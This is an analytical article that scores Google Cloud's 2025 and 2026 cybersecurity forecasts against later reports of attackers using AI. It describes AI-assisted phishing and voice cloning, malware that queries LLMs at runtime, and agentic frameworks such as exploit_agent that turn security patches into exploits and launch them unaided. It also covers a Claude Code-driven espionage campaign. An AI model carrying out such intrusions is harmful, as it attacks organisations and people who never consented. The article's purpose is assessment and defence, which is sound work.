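# Google Cloud's Cybersecurity Forecasts for 2025 and 2026: what they predicted about AI threats and what happened

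## What the reports are and how their predictions can be checked

The Cybersecurity Forecast is an annual report in which Google Cloud, the part of Google that sells computing and security services to organisations, describes the digital threats it expects in the coming year. Each edition comes out in November and is named after the following year. *Cybersecurity Forecast 2025* appeared on 13 November 2024 and *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* on 4 November 2025. A successor, which Google (2026) called "Security 2027", followed on 11 November 2026.

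Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, and Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant Consulting, appear in both editions. Two other executives, Sunil Potti and Phil Venables, appear in the 2025 edition, and Jon Ramsey, the head of Google Cloud Security, appears in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition also credits 26 contributors and the 2026 edition 37, with twelve people on both lists. The contributors include Google's threat researchers, its incident responders, the team that makes its security software, and the Office of the CISO (chief information security officer), a group of in-house advisers.

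Both editions begin with AI but give it only a few pages. The 2025 edition has three short entries on AI, followed by forecasts about state hackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and then many more on topics ranging from ransomware to quantum-safe encryption. The 2026 edition has six entries on AI, which is one of its three themes, alongside cybercrime and nation states.

### Who sees what

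Two of the teams that contributed to the forecasts also produce much of the evidence for checking them. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients, publishes M-Trends, yearly statistics from those investigations. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks state-backed and criminal hackers, publishes the AI Threat Tracker, a series on how attackers use AI. The AI Threat Tracker draws on Mandiant's investigations, GTIG's own research and misuse of Gemini, Google's large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text and code.

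Both teams see only part of how attackers use AI. GTIG can watch people misuse Gemini because their requests pass through Google's servers. It can't watch an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private machine in the same way, and it learns about the use of rivals' models only indirectly, from captured malware, criminal forums or the rivals' own disclosures. Mandiant sees the inside of a network only after the owner has noticed something wrong and hired Mandiant rather than a competitor. Even then, AI may leave no trace, because a phishing email drafted by an LLM looks like any other well-written phishing email. M-Trends has the same limits. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) combines field observations from both teams, so its agreement with the Tracker is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

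The wider public record also has gaps. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) lists among its limitations that some organisations underreport incidents and that incident databases are biased. Sources also cover some targets far better than others. Reports of AI attacks can therefore increase partly because more people are looking for them.

### Forecasts that disclaim prediction

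"When looking at the year ahead, we never make predictions," Google Cloud wrote at the start of the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition narrows the denial to "crystal ball" predictions. Both then describe the same method: the teams take the trends they can already see and set out what they expect if those trends go on. Venables and Godfrey (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for security chiefs, put it most directly, writing that the report "extrapolates from today's trends". (A colleague quoted further down the same newsletter began a sentence with "We predicted last year".)

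Extrapolation is a reasonable way to forecast, but it produces sentences that predict more of the same. In the 2025 edition's entry on attackers and AI, each of the first three sentences contains "continue" or "continued", and the fourth predicts "more evidence" of experimenting. The 2026 edition has bolder passages, but it also includes the sentence "We may also begin to see other AI threats increasingly being discussed", which contains three hedges and predicts more discussion of threats rather than attacks.

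Neither edition gives numerical probabilities for its predictions. The 2025 edition sometimes uses intelligence agencies' graded terms for likelihood, but it tends to use the strongest ones for claims that nobody disputes, such as that Russian espionage "will almost certainly continue" to serve Moscow's interests. The reports contain many numbers, but nearly all describe the past. The 2025 edition comes closest to setting a threshold when it predicts that the pace at which attackers exploit new software flaws will continue, "if not quicken".

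Security forecasts can be much more precise than Google Cloud's. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) charts how many software flaws the public catalogues would list over the following year, with an interval around each estimate. It also includes instructions for searching the US government's vulnerability database to see whether the forecast had failed. Catalogue entries are a lot easier to count than cloned voices, but for at least some of its claims, Google Cloud could have given a range, a date and a named data source with little effort.

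The launch posts and press coverage also make stronger claims than the reports do. The 2026 edition says "we may begin to see" criminals move their operations onto public blockchains "over the next few years", while its launch post, *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025), says threat actors "are expected to migrate core components". On software flaws, the 2025 edition's phrase "continue, if not quicken" became a statement in that year's launch post, *Emerging Threats* (Greenberg, 2024), that the time to exploit them "will continue to decrease". The trade press went further, with a "surge" in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud report warns of AI-driven cyberattacks and global extortion surge* (2025). It is therefore fairer to test the predictions as the reports word them.

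Individual staff also sometimes made bolder predictions than the report did. deSouza (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, presented the 2026 edition alongside comments from about a dozen advisers. One of them, Crystal Lister, wrote that the next year would bring "the first sustained, automated campaigns" in which AI finds and exploits flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Lister's forecast is more useful than most of the report because it could turn out false, but the report itself contains nothing so definite.

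Speakers at the launch of the 2025 edition were more cautious. According to Computing's *Google Cloud launches 2025 cybersecurity forecast*, Stuart McKenzie, who ran Mandiant's consulting business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told the audience that "we are still very early on in attacker use of AI". He said AI did not give an amateur the ability of a skilled attacker, though he thought a shift in that direction would begin. His colleague Jamie Collier expected AI to make unsophisticated attackers moderately more sophisticated, and called some of the talk of an AI arms race "lazy".

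McKenzie's remarks at the report's launch differ in tone from the report itself, which describes attackers as continuing their "rapid adoption" of AI. Both can be true, since adoption can be rapid from a low base. But McKenzie described the level of AI use, which gives later observers a baseline for measuring change, while the report describes only the direction. Google's message seems to have changed considerably by September 2026, judging by the headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

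### Four questions and four verdicts

Given forecasts of this kind, asking simply "did it come true?" lets far too much through. Four narrower questions do better:

1. Is the claim specific enough to check? Some conceivable state of the world at the end of the year has to count against it.
2. Had the thing already been observed when the report came out?
3. Did the direction hold? If Google Cloud expected more of something, was there more?
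4. Did the stated degree and timing hold? "Significant rise", "the norm" and "in 2026" are all commitments, even without numbers.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A prediction is *borne out* if events moved in the stated direction, as far and as soon as the wording implied. It is *partly borne out* if the direction was right but the change was smaller or later than implied, or if only some parts of a compound claim came true. It is *not shown* if public evidence does not establish the predicted change. Much of the activity in this field is hidden, so the change may still have happened. A prediction is *too vague to score* if almost any outcome would have satisfied it.

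A prediction that comes true still counts as correct if the practice it describes had already been observed when the forecast was published, but it earns less credit. Predicting in November that an existing practice will still be in use a year later is usually correct but seldom informative.

### A worked example: ransomware

The 2026 edition's forecast on extortion, which has little to do with AI, is an example of this. Google Cloud expected that ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), data theft and related extortion would "remain the most financially disruptive category of cybercrime globally". As evidence, it cited 2,302 victims named in the first quarter of 2025 on data leak sites, where gangs post the names and stolen files of organisations they are extorting. It said this was the highest quarterly count since it began tracking them in 2020. It also cited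 attacks on retail and food wholesale supply chains that had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

The extortion forecast is less specific than it appears, because it concerns financial disruption, while the figure of 2,302 counts victims listed on leak sites. A gang that lists fifty dentists adds more to that count than one that halts a carmaker's production, though the carmaker may lose more money. Google Cloud did not say how it would measure financial disruption or which other category might overtake extortion, so later leak-site counts cannot show whether extortion kept its ranking.

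The statistic also fits poorly with the sentence before it, which says that the volume of extortion continues "to escalate". If the first quarter of 2025 was still the record when the report came out in November, the second and third quarters must have been lower. The analysts may have been using figures that ended in the spring, but even so, a record set seven months before publication is weak evidence that extortion was still rising.

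The 2025 edition had already said that ransomware and extortion "are, and will continue to be" the most disruptive type of cybercrime. The 2026 edition repeats that forecast and adds the word "financially". A prediction of "no change" made in November 2025 would have given the same ranking and scored the same on any measure. Only a remark from Joyce, printed beside the text, went further, saying that the problem would "continue and increase", but it doesn't include a measure either. The year before, Carmakal had made a slightly riskier prediction, expecting the growth to come "likely with an increase outside the U.S."

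The ranking is therefore too vague to score. It can still be useful advice, for example if it leads a hospital to test its backups, but the entry gives almost no information about forecasting skill.

Predicting the status quo is a strong strategy in cybersecurity forecasting generally. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) described an 18-month contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which 30 of the 31 yes-or-no questions that reached an answer came out "no". The crowd was on the right side of 50 percent for 28 of the 31, two fewer than a participant who answered "no" every time would have got. The crowd's actual probabilities scored better than usual for the site, though the organisers could not rule out that the questions were easy. Most of those questions asked about dramatic new events, so the status quo meant that nothing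 happened. In Google Cloud's forecasts the status quo is usually a continuing trend, but predicting it is just as hard to beat. The organisers recommended recording a baseline of expert expectations before any future contest, and the question about prior observation serves roughly the same purpose here.

Several questions in the same contest became unanswerable because Emsisoft, Microsoft and Proofpoint each stopped publishing a statistic that the organisers had expected to see again. A forecast can therefore become impossible to check even if it is well worded.

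### The seller as forecaster

Google sells many of the defences its forecasts recommend. The 2025 edition predicted "mass adoption" of cloud-based systems for collecting and searching security logs, a product Google Cloud sells. Dito, a reseller, added its own foreword to a copy of that edition and used it to advertise help installing the product. In the 2026 edition, an entry on attacks against the software that runs virtual machines ends by recommending Google's managed VMware service. In the newsletter on that edition, deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, advised that every organisation "should deploy something like our Model Armor", a Google filter for AI models.

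In Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Predictions Are a Window into a Vendor's Roadmap and Business Priorities* (2026), Ignacio Sbampato, who used to oversee predictions at the security company ESET, wrote that vendors publish them in the autumn because that is when customers set their budgets. He said the predictions tend to reinforce what the vendor already sells and prepare buyers for what it will sell next. One of his examples is a company that sells automated defence and forecasts that AI will greatly strengthen attackers. He found that forecast "very convenient", though he did not think it was wrong.

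The conflict of interest also affects the evidence. Three of the four people who signed Google Cloud's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor, had contributed to both forecasts. The same day, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented the Tracker's findings together with a product, Google AI Threat Defense. Even if they invent nothing, people who expected a trend, and whose employer sells a product to counter it, will notice the trend and write it up.

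Google's reply, in effect, is that hardly anyone else can know. The 2026 edition cites the firm's "unique, integrated frontline visibility", from Mandiant's casework to its worldwide threat tracking. That's sales language, but the claim has considerable merit. Few organisations see as many intrusions, and without Google's evidence some of the predictions could hardly be tested. Sbampato also conceded that mature companies, with better data and more internal debate, tend to make more substantial predictions.

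The reply is stronger for describing the present than for predicting the future, because seeing more break-ins than anyone else doesn't by itself make someone a good forecaster. *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, a master's thesis by Chenette, tested the assumption behind annual security predictions, that experts anticipate events better because of what they know. It compared security professionals with other IT workers across 20 surveys and could not support the claim that the security professionals' judgment was distinct. This is one thesis, and its participants did not have access to Mandiant's case files.

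Vendors' own scorecards can't fill the gap. Rapid7's *2025 Cybersecurity Predictions* asks how many experts ever look back at how their forecasts fared, and neither edition of Google's report reviews the one before. Some competitors do grade their own forecasts, usually generously. Cyble found that its forecasts for 2025 had come true "with remarkable precision". Kaspersky's *Advanced threat predictions for 2026* (Kucherin, 2026) marked seven of eight predictions as fulfilled. One was that sophisticated hacking groups would use deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people or things), and it was marked as fulfilled because of a single campaign with forged South Korean military identity cards. The prediction was worded loosely enough for one case to fulfil it, so the result tells us little about 2025. HarfangLab's *2026 Threatscape report* (2026) is stricter. It counts four predictions as fulfilled,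 two as partly fulfilled and one as unfulfilled, and notes that a couple of them were hard to judge because public data was lacking.

A favourable verdict on a Google forecast is provisional when it rests only on Google's later findings. Confirmation from a rival, a government agency or a court record is stronger evidence. Google's own analysts are also credible when they report that something they forecast has been slow to arrive, because they had reason to find the opposite.

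## Phishing, cloned voices and deepfakes

Many break-ins begin with social engineering, in which someone persuades an employee to give up a password or approve a login. Its best-known form is phishing, which uses fraudulent messages that appear to come from a trusted sender. Vishing is the same trick over the telephone. Both forecasts predicted that AI would help attackers with social engineering, and the 2026 edition named a criminal group.

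### What Google Cloud predicted

For 2025, Google Cloud expected "continued use" of AI to develop and scale "more convincing" phishing, vishing and text-message attacks. It expected spies and criminals to keep using deepfakes for identity theft, fraud and bypassing the know-your-customer checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use to verify new customers' identities. In the same entry, it predicted that companies would "increasingly struggle" against "more frequent and effective compromises".

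A separate entry covered information operations, which are covert campaigns by states and their helpers to sway public opinion. Google Cloud expected their operators to use generative AI to produce more content, make it more persuasive and give fake personas believable backgrounds.

The 2026 edition is more specific in places. Google Cloud expected "sophisticated threat actors like ShinyHunters (UNC6240)" to speed up their use of AI-enabled social engineering and the number of such attacks to rise. Criminals use the name ShinyHunters to extort companies whose data they hold, and UNC6240 is Google's label for the activity. Google Cloud also said vishing was "poised to incorporate AI-driven voice cloning", which would let a caller sound like a particular executive or member of the IT staff. In its entry on North Korea, it predicted that deepfake videos would "become more prevalent" as a way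 to win the trust of valuable targets.

Much of this was already happening when the forecasts were published. The 2025 edition links to an earlier Google post about AI voice spoofing in vishing attacks, and the 2026 edition dates attackers' extensive use of AI for research and phishing messages to 2024. An article in The Cipher Brief describes how GTIG watched AI turn from "a novel party trick" into a standard tool over eight years. Some early users were influence campaigns that gave fake accounts computer-generated faces. The 2026 edition made the riskier predictions that criminals would start cloning voices for calls that had worked very well without cloning, and that North Korea's use of deepfake video would spread.

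### How AI enters an attack

Attackers first have to work out whom to approach. LLMs can help because much of that work is reading public web pages and sorting names. In the AI Threat Tracker of May 2026, Google Cloud described people asking models to map the finance, internal security and human resources departments of large companies, along with their outside partners. One person asked for the exact make and model of a target's computer and for photographs of the person using it.

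An LLM can turn research on a target into a fluent email in the target's own language, then write a different one for each of the target's colleagues. It can also draft replies, so the exchange can run for weeks before the attacker asks for anything. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), a summary of GTIG's September findings, reports that one China-linked group prompted several models and got both phishing lures and attack code.

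Finally, the attacker can add a fake voice or face. A voice-cloning program learns the sound of a person's voice from recordings and produces new speech in it. The attacker can type the words, or speak them and let the program change the voice. In the second case, a human still runs the conversation. For video, the attacker prepares a clip beforehand or lays another person's face over their own during a call. To pass an identity check, a forger usually also needs a document that matches the face.

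Google reports few cloned voices partly because of where it can look. It can see people misuse Gemini for the research and writing, but it can't listen in on a call to a help desk. The only cloned voice in the May 2026 Tracker came from an influence campaign, which Google's analysts could find on the open internet.

### How intruders got in during 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, found that phishing emails accounted for fewer break-ins than before. If AI had made these emails much more effective, they might be expected to account for more. The table gives the main routes by which intruders first got in. The middle column covers investigations in which Mandiant could identify the route, and the right-hand column covers break-ins to cloud systems.

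| Route | All investigations | Cloud break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% | 17% |

Email phishing accounted for 22% of investigations in 2022, 17% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. It fell to 6% in a year when, according to Mandiant, attackers were using AI more for social engineering.

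That doesn't show that AI-written emails fail, because email's share of the total can shrink while the number of successful emails holds steady. Mandiant also changed its categories for this edition to separate live deception from messages sent in the hope of a click, which may account for some of the change. In another 10% of cases, a different group had already broken in and left a way open, and that first group may well have used phishing. Mandiant also puts ClickFix, in which a web page tells visitors to run a command to fix an invented problem, in its own category. Dozens of groups adopted this trick in 2025.

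A bigger limitation here is that the M-Trends sample contains only Mandiant's clients. It leaves out pensioners who lose savings to a text message and banks that open accounts for people who don't exist. M-Trends can therefore test the forecast about phishing as a way into companies, but it is of very little use for testing the forecasts about consumer fraud and identity checks.

The figures for voice phishing do fit the forecast. It became the second most common route into victims' systems overall, by one percentage point, and the most common route into cloud systems. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) calls this "a surge". Voice phishing rose even though financially motivated groups, which made many of the calls, fell from 55% to 41% of the groups Mandiant observed.

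The move from email to telephone has a good explanation that doesn't involve AI. Companies have spent years installing software that blocks suspicious email, but nothing comparable screens a conversation. Mandiant similarly describes live deception as "significantly more resilient against automated technical controls".

### More calls or cloned voices?

The calls that made ShinyHunters notorious came in the first half of 2025. The callers, whom Mandiant tracks as UNC6040, persuaded employees to hand over credentials and to authorise an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate online business application. UNC6040 then used the application's access to copy company data in bulk. Victims received extortion notes signed ShinyHunters only after a long delay, so GTIG gave the extortion a separate label, UNC6240.

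This conflicts with the forecast, which credits UNC6240 with the success of the calls. M-Trends is itself inconsistent, because its chapter on cloud break-ins also attributes the vishing campaigns to UNC6240. Anyone checking what UNC6240 did in 2026 first has to decide whether the label includes the callers.

A second group, UNC3944, which overlaps with the hackers known as Scattered Spider, called company help desks, pretended to be employees, and asked for new passwords and changes to two-factor authentication. CyberScoop (2026) described such calls as a hallmark of The Com, the loose criminal collective to which Scattered Spider belongs.

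Neither trick needs a cloned voice. A large company's help desk seldom knows what a given employee sounds like, and most employees could not recognize everyone in IT by voice. The caller needs a plausible manner and a few correct details, and an LLM can help find the details. Cloning helps most when the target knows the speaker, for example when a finance director gets a call from the chief executive. The forecast named both executives and IT staff, but the case for cloning is much stronger for executives.

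Mandiant's definition of live deception refers to "a live person steering the conversation in real-time". This describes an ordinary human caller, but it would also cover one who speaks through voice-changing software. Investigators generally arrive after the event, and unless someone recorded the call, they have only the victim's memory of a voice that was meant to be convincing. The 11% is therefore a count of successful calls, and nobody can work out from it how many used cloned voices.

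Overall, Mandiant didn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches "were the direct result of AI". It attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. This judgement deserves some weight because Mandiant had reason to find the opposite. But "direct result" is a demanding standard. An LLM could contribute to a breach without directly causing it, for example by finding the right person to ring and suggesting what to say. The 2025 edition predicted only that AI would "augment and assist" attackers.

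The evidence for 2026 is better on how attackers used AI than on its effects. Google Cloud reported in February that attackers had achieved "productivity gains" in social engineering in the last quarter of 2025, and the May Tracker added the examples of AI-assisted research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also covers scams and fraud, one of its seven areas of harm, in its account of operations that the AI company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These sources describe what people tried to do with language models, but they don't establish how many victims the attackers fooled or whether those victims heard a synthetic voice.

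### North Korean impersonators

North Korean hackers pose as recruiters or business contacts to rob cryptocurrency firms, and North Korean IT workers take remote jobs abroad under assumed names. The 2025 edition predicted that the IT workers would go on using "stolen and fabricated identities" but didn't mention them using deepfakes. The 2026 edition described the hackers using deepfake video and fake job-assessment web pages to target "high-value personnel".

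Mandiant traced 6% of the intrusions in its 2025 sample to insiders, up from 5% the year before, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers. They also helped raise the median time that intruders went unnoticed from 11 days to 14. Deepfakes could help such workers pass video interviews, but Mandiant's figures don't show whether they used them to get hired.

Google (2025) reported the day after the 2026 edition came out that state-backed groups, including North Korean ones, had tried to use AI for reconnaissance and for writing phishing lures. Mandiant also lists UNC1069, a group that Google links to North Korea, among its campaigns for 2025, and refers readers to a Google report whose title mentions "AI-Enabled Social Engineering" against the cryptocurrency sector. A campaign from 2025 is more useful as a baseline for the forecast than as a test of it. "More prevalent" compares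 one year with another, and Google Cloud didn't say how common deepfake video was when it made the prediction.

### Influence campaigns

The best-documented case of suspected voice cloning in 2026 came from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that has long used the branding of well-known media. Google Cloud described the campaign's videos in May. They combined part of a real news report with a new montage and a voice-over that sounded like the original reporter. GTIG inferred the use of AI from how closely the voices matched, and consistently called the cloning "suspected".

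GTIG treated this as an improvement on an old method. It also reported that people working for Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. AI-generated narration was also becoming more common, according to GTIG. But it had not seen any of the material these users requested from Gemini appear publicly, and it concluded that none of their attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities" for influence campaigns.

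The same report's executive summary is much more dramatic. It describes AI tools fabricating "digital consensus" by generating deepfakes "at scale", with Operation Overload as the example. The body of the report describes a few doctored videos and doesn't establish the scale. Someone who read only the summary would think the forecast was more accurate than it was.

Little had changed by September. According to Mitchell's summary of GTIG's findings that month, AI had made influence operators more productive at translation, writing and building personas but had not brought a major advance. Iranian operators had used it to write prompts for image generators, which made pictures for false personas. GTIG had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots, which could argue with real people, in a live campaign.

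The 2026 edition also predicted that pro-Russian campaigns would probably intensify against the United States and other Western countries. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) reported Google's finding in June that these campaigns had expanded their targeting from Ukraine to the United States and Europe. The forecast got the direction right, but the confirmation again comes from Google, and a change of target doesn't depend on AI.

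How much the productivity gains matter is debatable. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence* argues that the more serious danger is a slow build-up of low-level distortion that erodes trust in institutions. On that view, a large volume of content does harm even if no single video persuades anyone. But the paper concedes that causal links between such campaigns and people's behaviour are hard to establish. Extra content also matters only if people see it, and Google Cloud itself judged in the 2025 edition that pro-Beijing campaigns were "largely ineffective" at attracting real engagement, apart from isolated successes.

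### Verdicts

The forecasts for 2025 were most accurate in predicting that attackers would keep using AI, which was also easier to predict, and less accurate about what AI would achieve. The prediction about deepfakes in fraud and identity checks is too weak to test usefully. It said only that their use would "continue", and the forged South Korean military identity cards that Kaspersky counted as support for its own forecast would arguably be enough to confirm that.

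Two of the 2026 predictions are about how common something would become during the year. They cannot be judged yet, because Mandiant's figures for 2026 will not appear until the next M-Trends. Police complaints or other security firms' counts could settle part of the question sooner, but only if they separate calls that used cloned voices from ordinary calls.

| Prediction | Verdict | Deciding point |
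|---|---|---|
| 2025: AI scales more convincing phishing, vishing and text-message attacks | Partly borne out | Attackers kept using AI for research and lures, but nothing ties the rise in successful calls to it |
| 2025: deepfakes serve identity theft, fraud and the defeat of identity checks | Too vague to score | A single new case would satisfy it |
| 2025: influence campaigns use AI for volume, persuasion and personas | Partly borne out | Output and personas improved, but evidence of greater persuasion is lacking |
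| 2026: groups such as ShinyHunters speed up AI-enabled deception, and attacks increase | No verdict yet | The M-Trends count covers 2025 |
| 2026: vishing takes up voice cloning | Too vague to score | "Poised to" sets neither a date nor an amount |
| 2026: North Korean deepfake video becomes more common | No verdict yet | The forecast gave no starting level |

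## Attackers' adoption of AI, from assistance to autonomous attacks

Attackers also use LLMs for technical work, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Some now hand parts of an attack to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little or no human direction. Google Cloud expected attackers to experiment with technical uses in 2025 and to use AI routinely, with more automation, in 2026.

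### From experiments to "the norm"

For 2025, Google Cloud expected "more evidence of threat actors experimenting with AI" to research software flaws, develop code and study targets. It also expected more demand for LLMs without safety restrictions. The average time-to-exploit, the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploitation, had dropped from 32 days to five, and Google Cloud expected that pace to hold or quicken. It warned that companies would "increasingly struggle" with the combined effect of these trends.

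The 2025 edition used the phrase "augment and assist" for AI's role, which describes a tool that attackers use, far short of an agent that runs an attack. Jamie Collier went a little further at the launch. According to Infosecurity's *AI Threat to Escalate in 2025, Google Cloud Warns*, he said attackers' use of LLMs to develop malware was still anecdotal but would probably take off the following year.

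The 2026 edition was more ambitious. Briefly's *10 ways AI can inflict unprecedented damage in 2026* quotes its main claim, that attackers' use of AI would "transition decisively from the exception to the norm". The claim begins "In 2026 and beyond", so it has no deadline. Google Cloud also expected attackers to adopt agentic systems to automate steps of an attack. Virtualization Review's *Google Cloud Predicts AI Driven Cyber Threat Surge in 2026* (2025) summarised this as the use of AI throughout a campaign.

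### Malware that consults a model

In January 2025, GTIG found that AI was making attackers more productive. By November, GTIG had seen them go further and experiment with new kinds of AI-enabled malware, Joyce wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*.

The clearest examples were two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Unlike conventional malware, which carries its instructions with it, these programs request some of theirs from an LLM while they run. This lets them produce new code on demand and disguise themselves from security software. Google said GTIG had not seen this before and called the technique "still nascent". Collier's forecast that AI-assisted malware would take off in 2025 was therefore somewhat early.

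GTIG published these findings on 5 November 2025, one day after the 2026 edition came out, so the forecast's contributors very probably knew about the malware. The forecast refers to "novel use cases observed in 2025".

Google's evidence gave less support to its prediction about agents. In February 2026, three months after the forecast, GTIG was still describing mostly experiments. It reported that attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in agentic AI to help them develop malware and tools, and it described HONESTCUE, an experimental malware family that used Gemini to write the code for the next stage of an infection.

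The February report also described Xanthorox, a service that sellers on criminal forums advertised as an independent AI model but that actually relied on commercial models. Such services suggest that there are buyers for unrestricted models, though a seller's advertisement is weak evidence of how many. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that in November Google also found criminals stealing access to paid AI services and reselling it. Many attackers apparently wanted capable mainstream models more than ones built for crime.

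### A zero-day exploit made with AI

In May 2026, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix. Bonifield reported that well-known criminal groups planned to use the exploit for a "mass exploitation event", and that it would have let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* said the company's discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

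GTIG inferred the use of AI partly from the exploit's code. According to Bonifield, the code included a "hallucinated" CVSS score, a standard rating of a software flaw's severity. A human author would have little reason to invent a rating, while LLMs often add plausible but false details. The invented score is good evidence that a model wrote at least some of the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because someone could have found it by hand and then asked an LLM to write the exploit.

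GTIG said it "believed" AI was involved. By September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described the case as "confirmed".

The May Tracker also covered less dramatic uses. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes how APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a network that hides the origin of traffic. It also describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. The security company ESET found PROMPTSPY first, so Google is not the only source of evidence for it.

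Google Cloud summed up the change since February as a move towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models. The individual cases are well described, but they don't show that attackers are using the models on that scale.

### Agents in live intrusions

The September Tracker described a much more automated attack. A criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used them to launch a campaign against others. The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a group of agents, which scanned for weaknesses and collected passwords and other credentials. The agents fixed errors and changed the network addresses they used without an operator. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and yielded thousands of credentials.

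CyberInsider reported that GTIG's researchers saw nothing new in the campaign's hacking techniques but were impressed by how quickly and independently the agents combined existing ones. GTIG also found an exposed server with an agentic platform called Recon, which later organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets. A China-linked espionage group tried, without success, to build an agent that could study a target and choose its next action.

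*ARTEX and Friends* (Blum, Mainor and colleagues, 30 October) described recent intrusions in which attackers used agentic frameworks, ready-made software for coordinating several agents, including one called ARTEX. *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reported that attackers in one campaign got deep into a victim's systems in fifteen minutes. In another sequence, ARTEX produced 27 events in 23 seconds while testing its permissions in a cloud account.

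Other attackers adapted open-source frameworks made for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems to find weak points. Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that one attacker used the CAIRN framework during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another used a modified version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October. These frameworks automated separate steps of an intrusion, almost exactly as Google Cloud had forecast.

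### How autonomous was exploit_agent?

On 16 November 2026, GTIG described a system called exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) presented it as an attack "run end-to-end" by AI. Researchers had found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. The data suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in Russian suggested that a developer or user spoke the language, but GTIG didn't name a group or a state.

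Exploit_agent took advantage of the delay between the release of a security update and its installation. The changes in an update show roughly where the flaw was. Exploit_agent used several LLMs to compare popular web software before and after each update, infer the flaw, write an exploit and, without needing human approval, launch it against systems that had not yet installed the update.

Otto quotes GTIG's claim that attackers used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with nobody directing the process. Kelli Vanderlee of GTIG, quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), described the same steps of finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access. Both statements cover the break-in, after which an intruder usually explores the network, looks for passwords and takes data. The server held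 scripts for some of this later work, but neither statement establishes that AI agents ran them unaided.

Otto went further than GTIG, writing that no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion". Lazzaroni more cautiously described "limited" human intervention and concluded that attacks were not yet fully autonomous. GTIG's wording supports a view between the two, in which the route from security update to break-in was automated and the amount of human work afterwards is unknown.

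Someone also built and installed the framework beforehand. A comment in its settings marked where the user should enter the keys for paid AI services. The concentration on French sites suggests that someone chose the targets too.

The system's success rate is also unknown. Matthews noted that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the attackers had breached with it. The stolen data shows that the operator broke into at least one target, but the server also held password-guessing scripts, so some of the data may have come from simpler attacks. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system went from a published fix to "an attempted break-in", an apt description because it doesn't claim that the break-in succeeded.

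Exploit_agent and similar tools were fast but conspicuous. Riley reported that unrestricted automation leaves a "noisy forensic trail", which makes the tools easier to detect. A system that tries everything at once produces failed requests and other unusual activity, while a human intruder may wait for weeks to avoid notice. Google also told Matthews that some AI-generated exploits failed.

Riley presented exploit_agent as a reversal of September, when GTIG said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. According to CyberInsider's more precise account, GTIG was referring only to pipelines that find and exploit *zero-days*. Exploit_agent worked from published updates, so the software's makers already knew about the flaws. GTIG had therefore still not reported a fully autonomous zero-day pipeline in use against real targets. It thought attackers might prefer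 known flaws anyway, because an update gives a model a limited amount of code to search.

### Evidence from outside Google

A year earlier, Anthropic had described a largely automated campaign, which it detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. As Lazzaroni recounts, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few important decisions. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) described the human role as quality control and minor adjustments.

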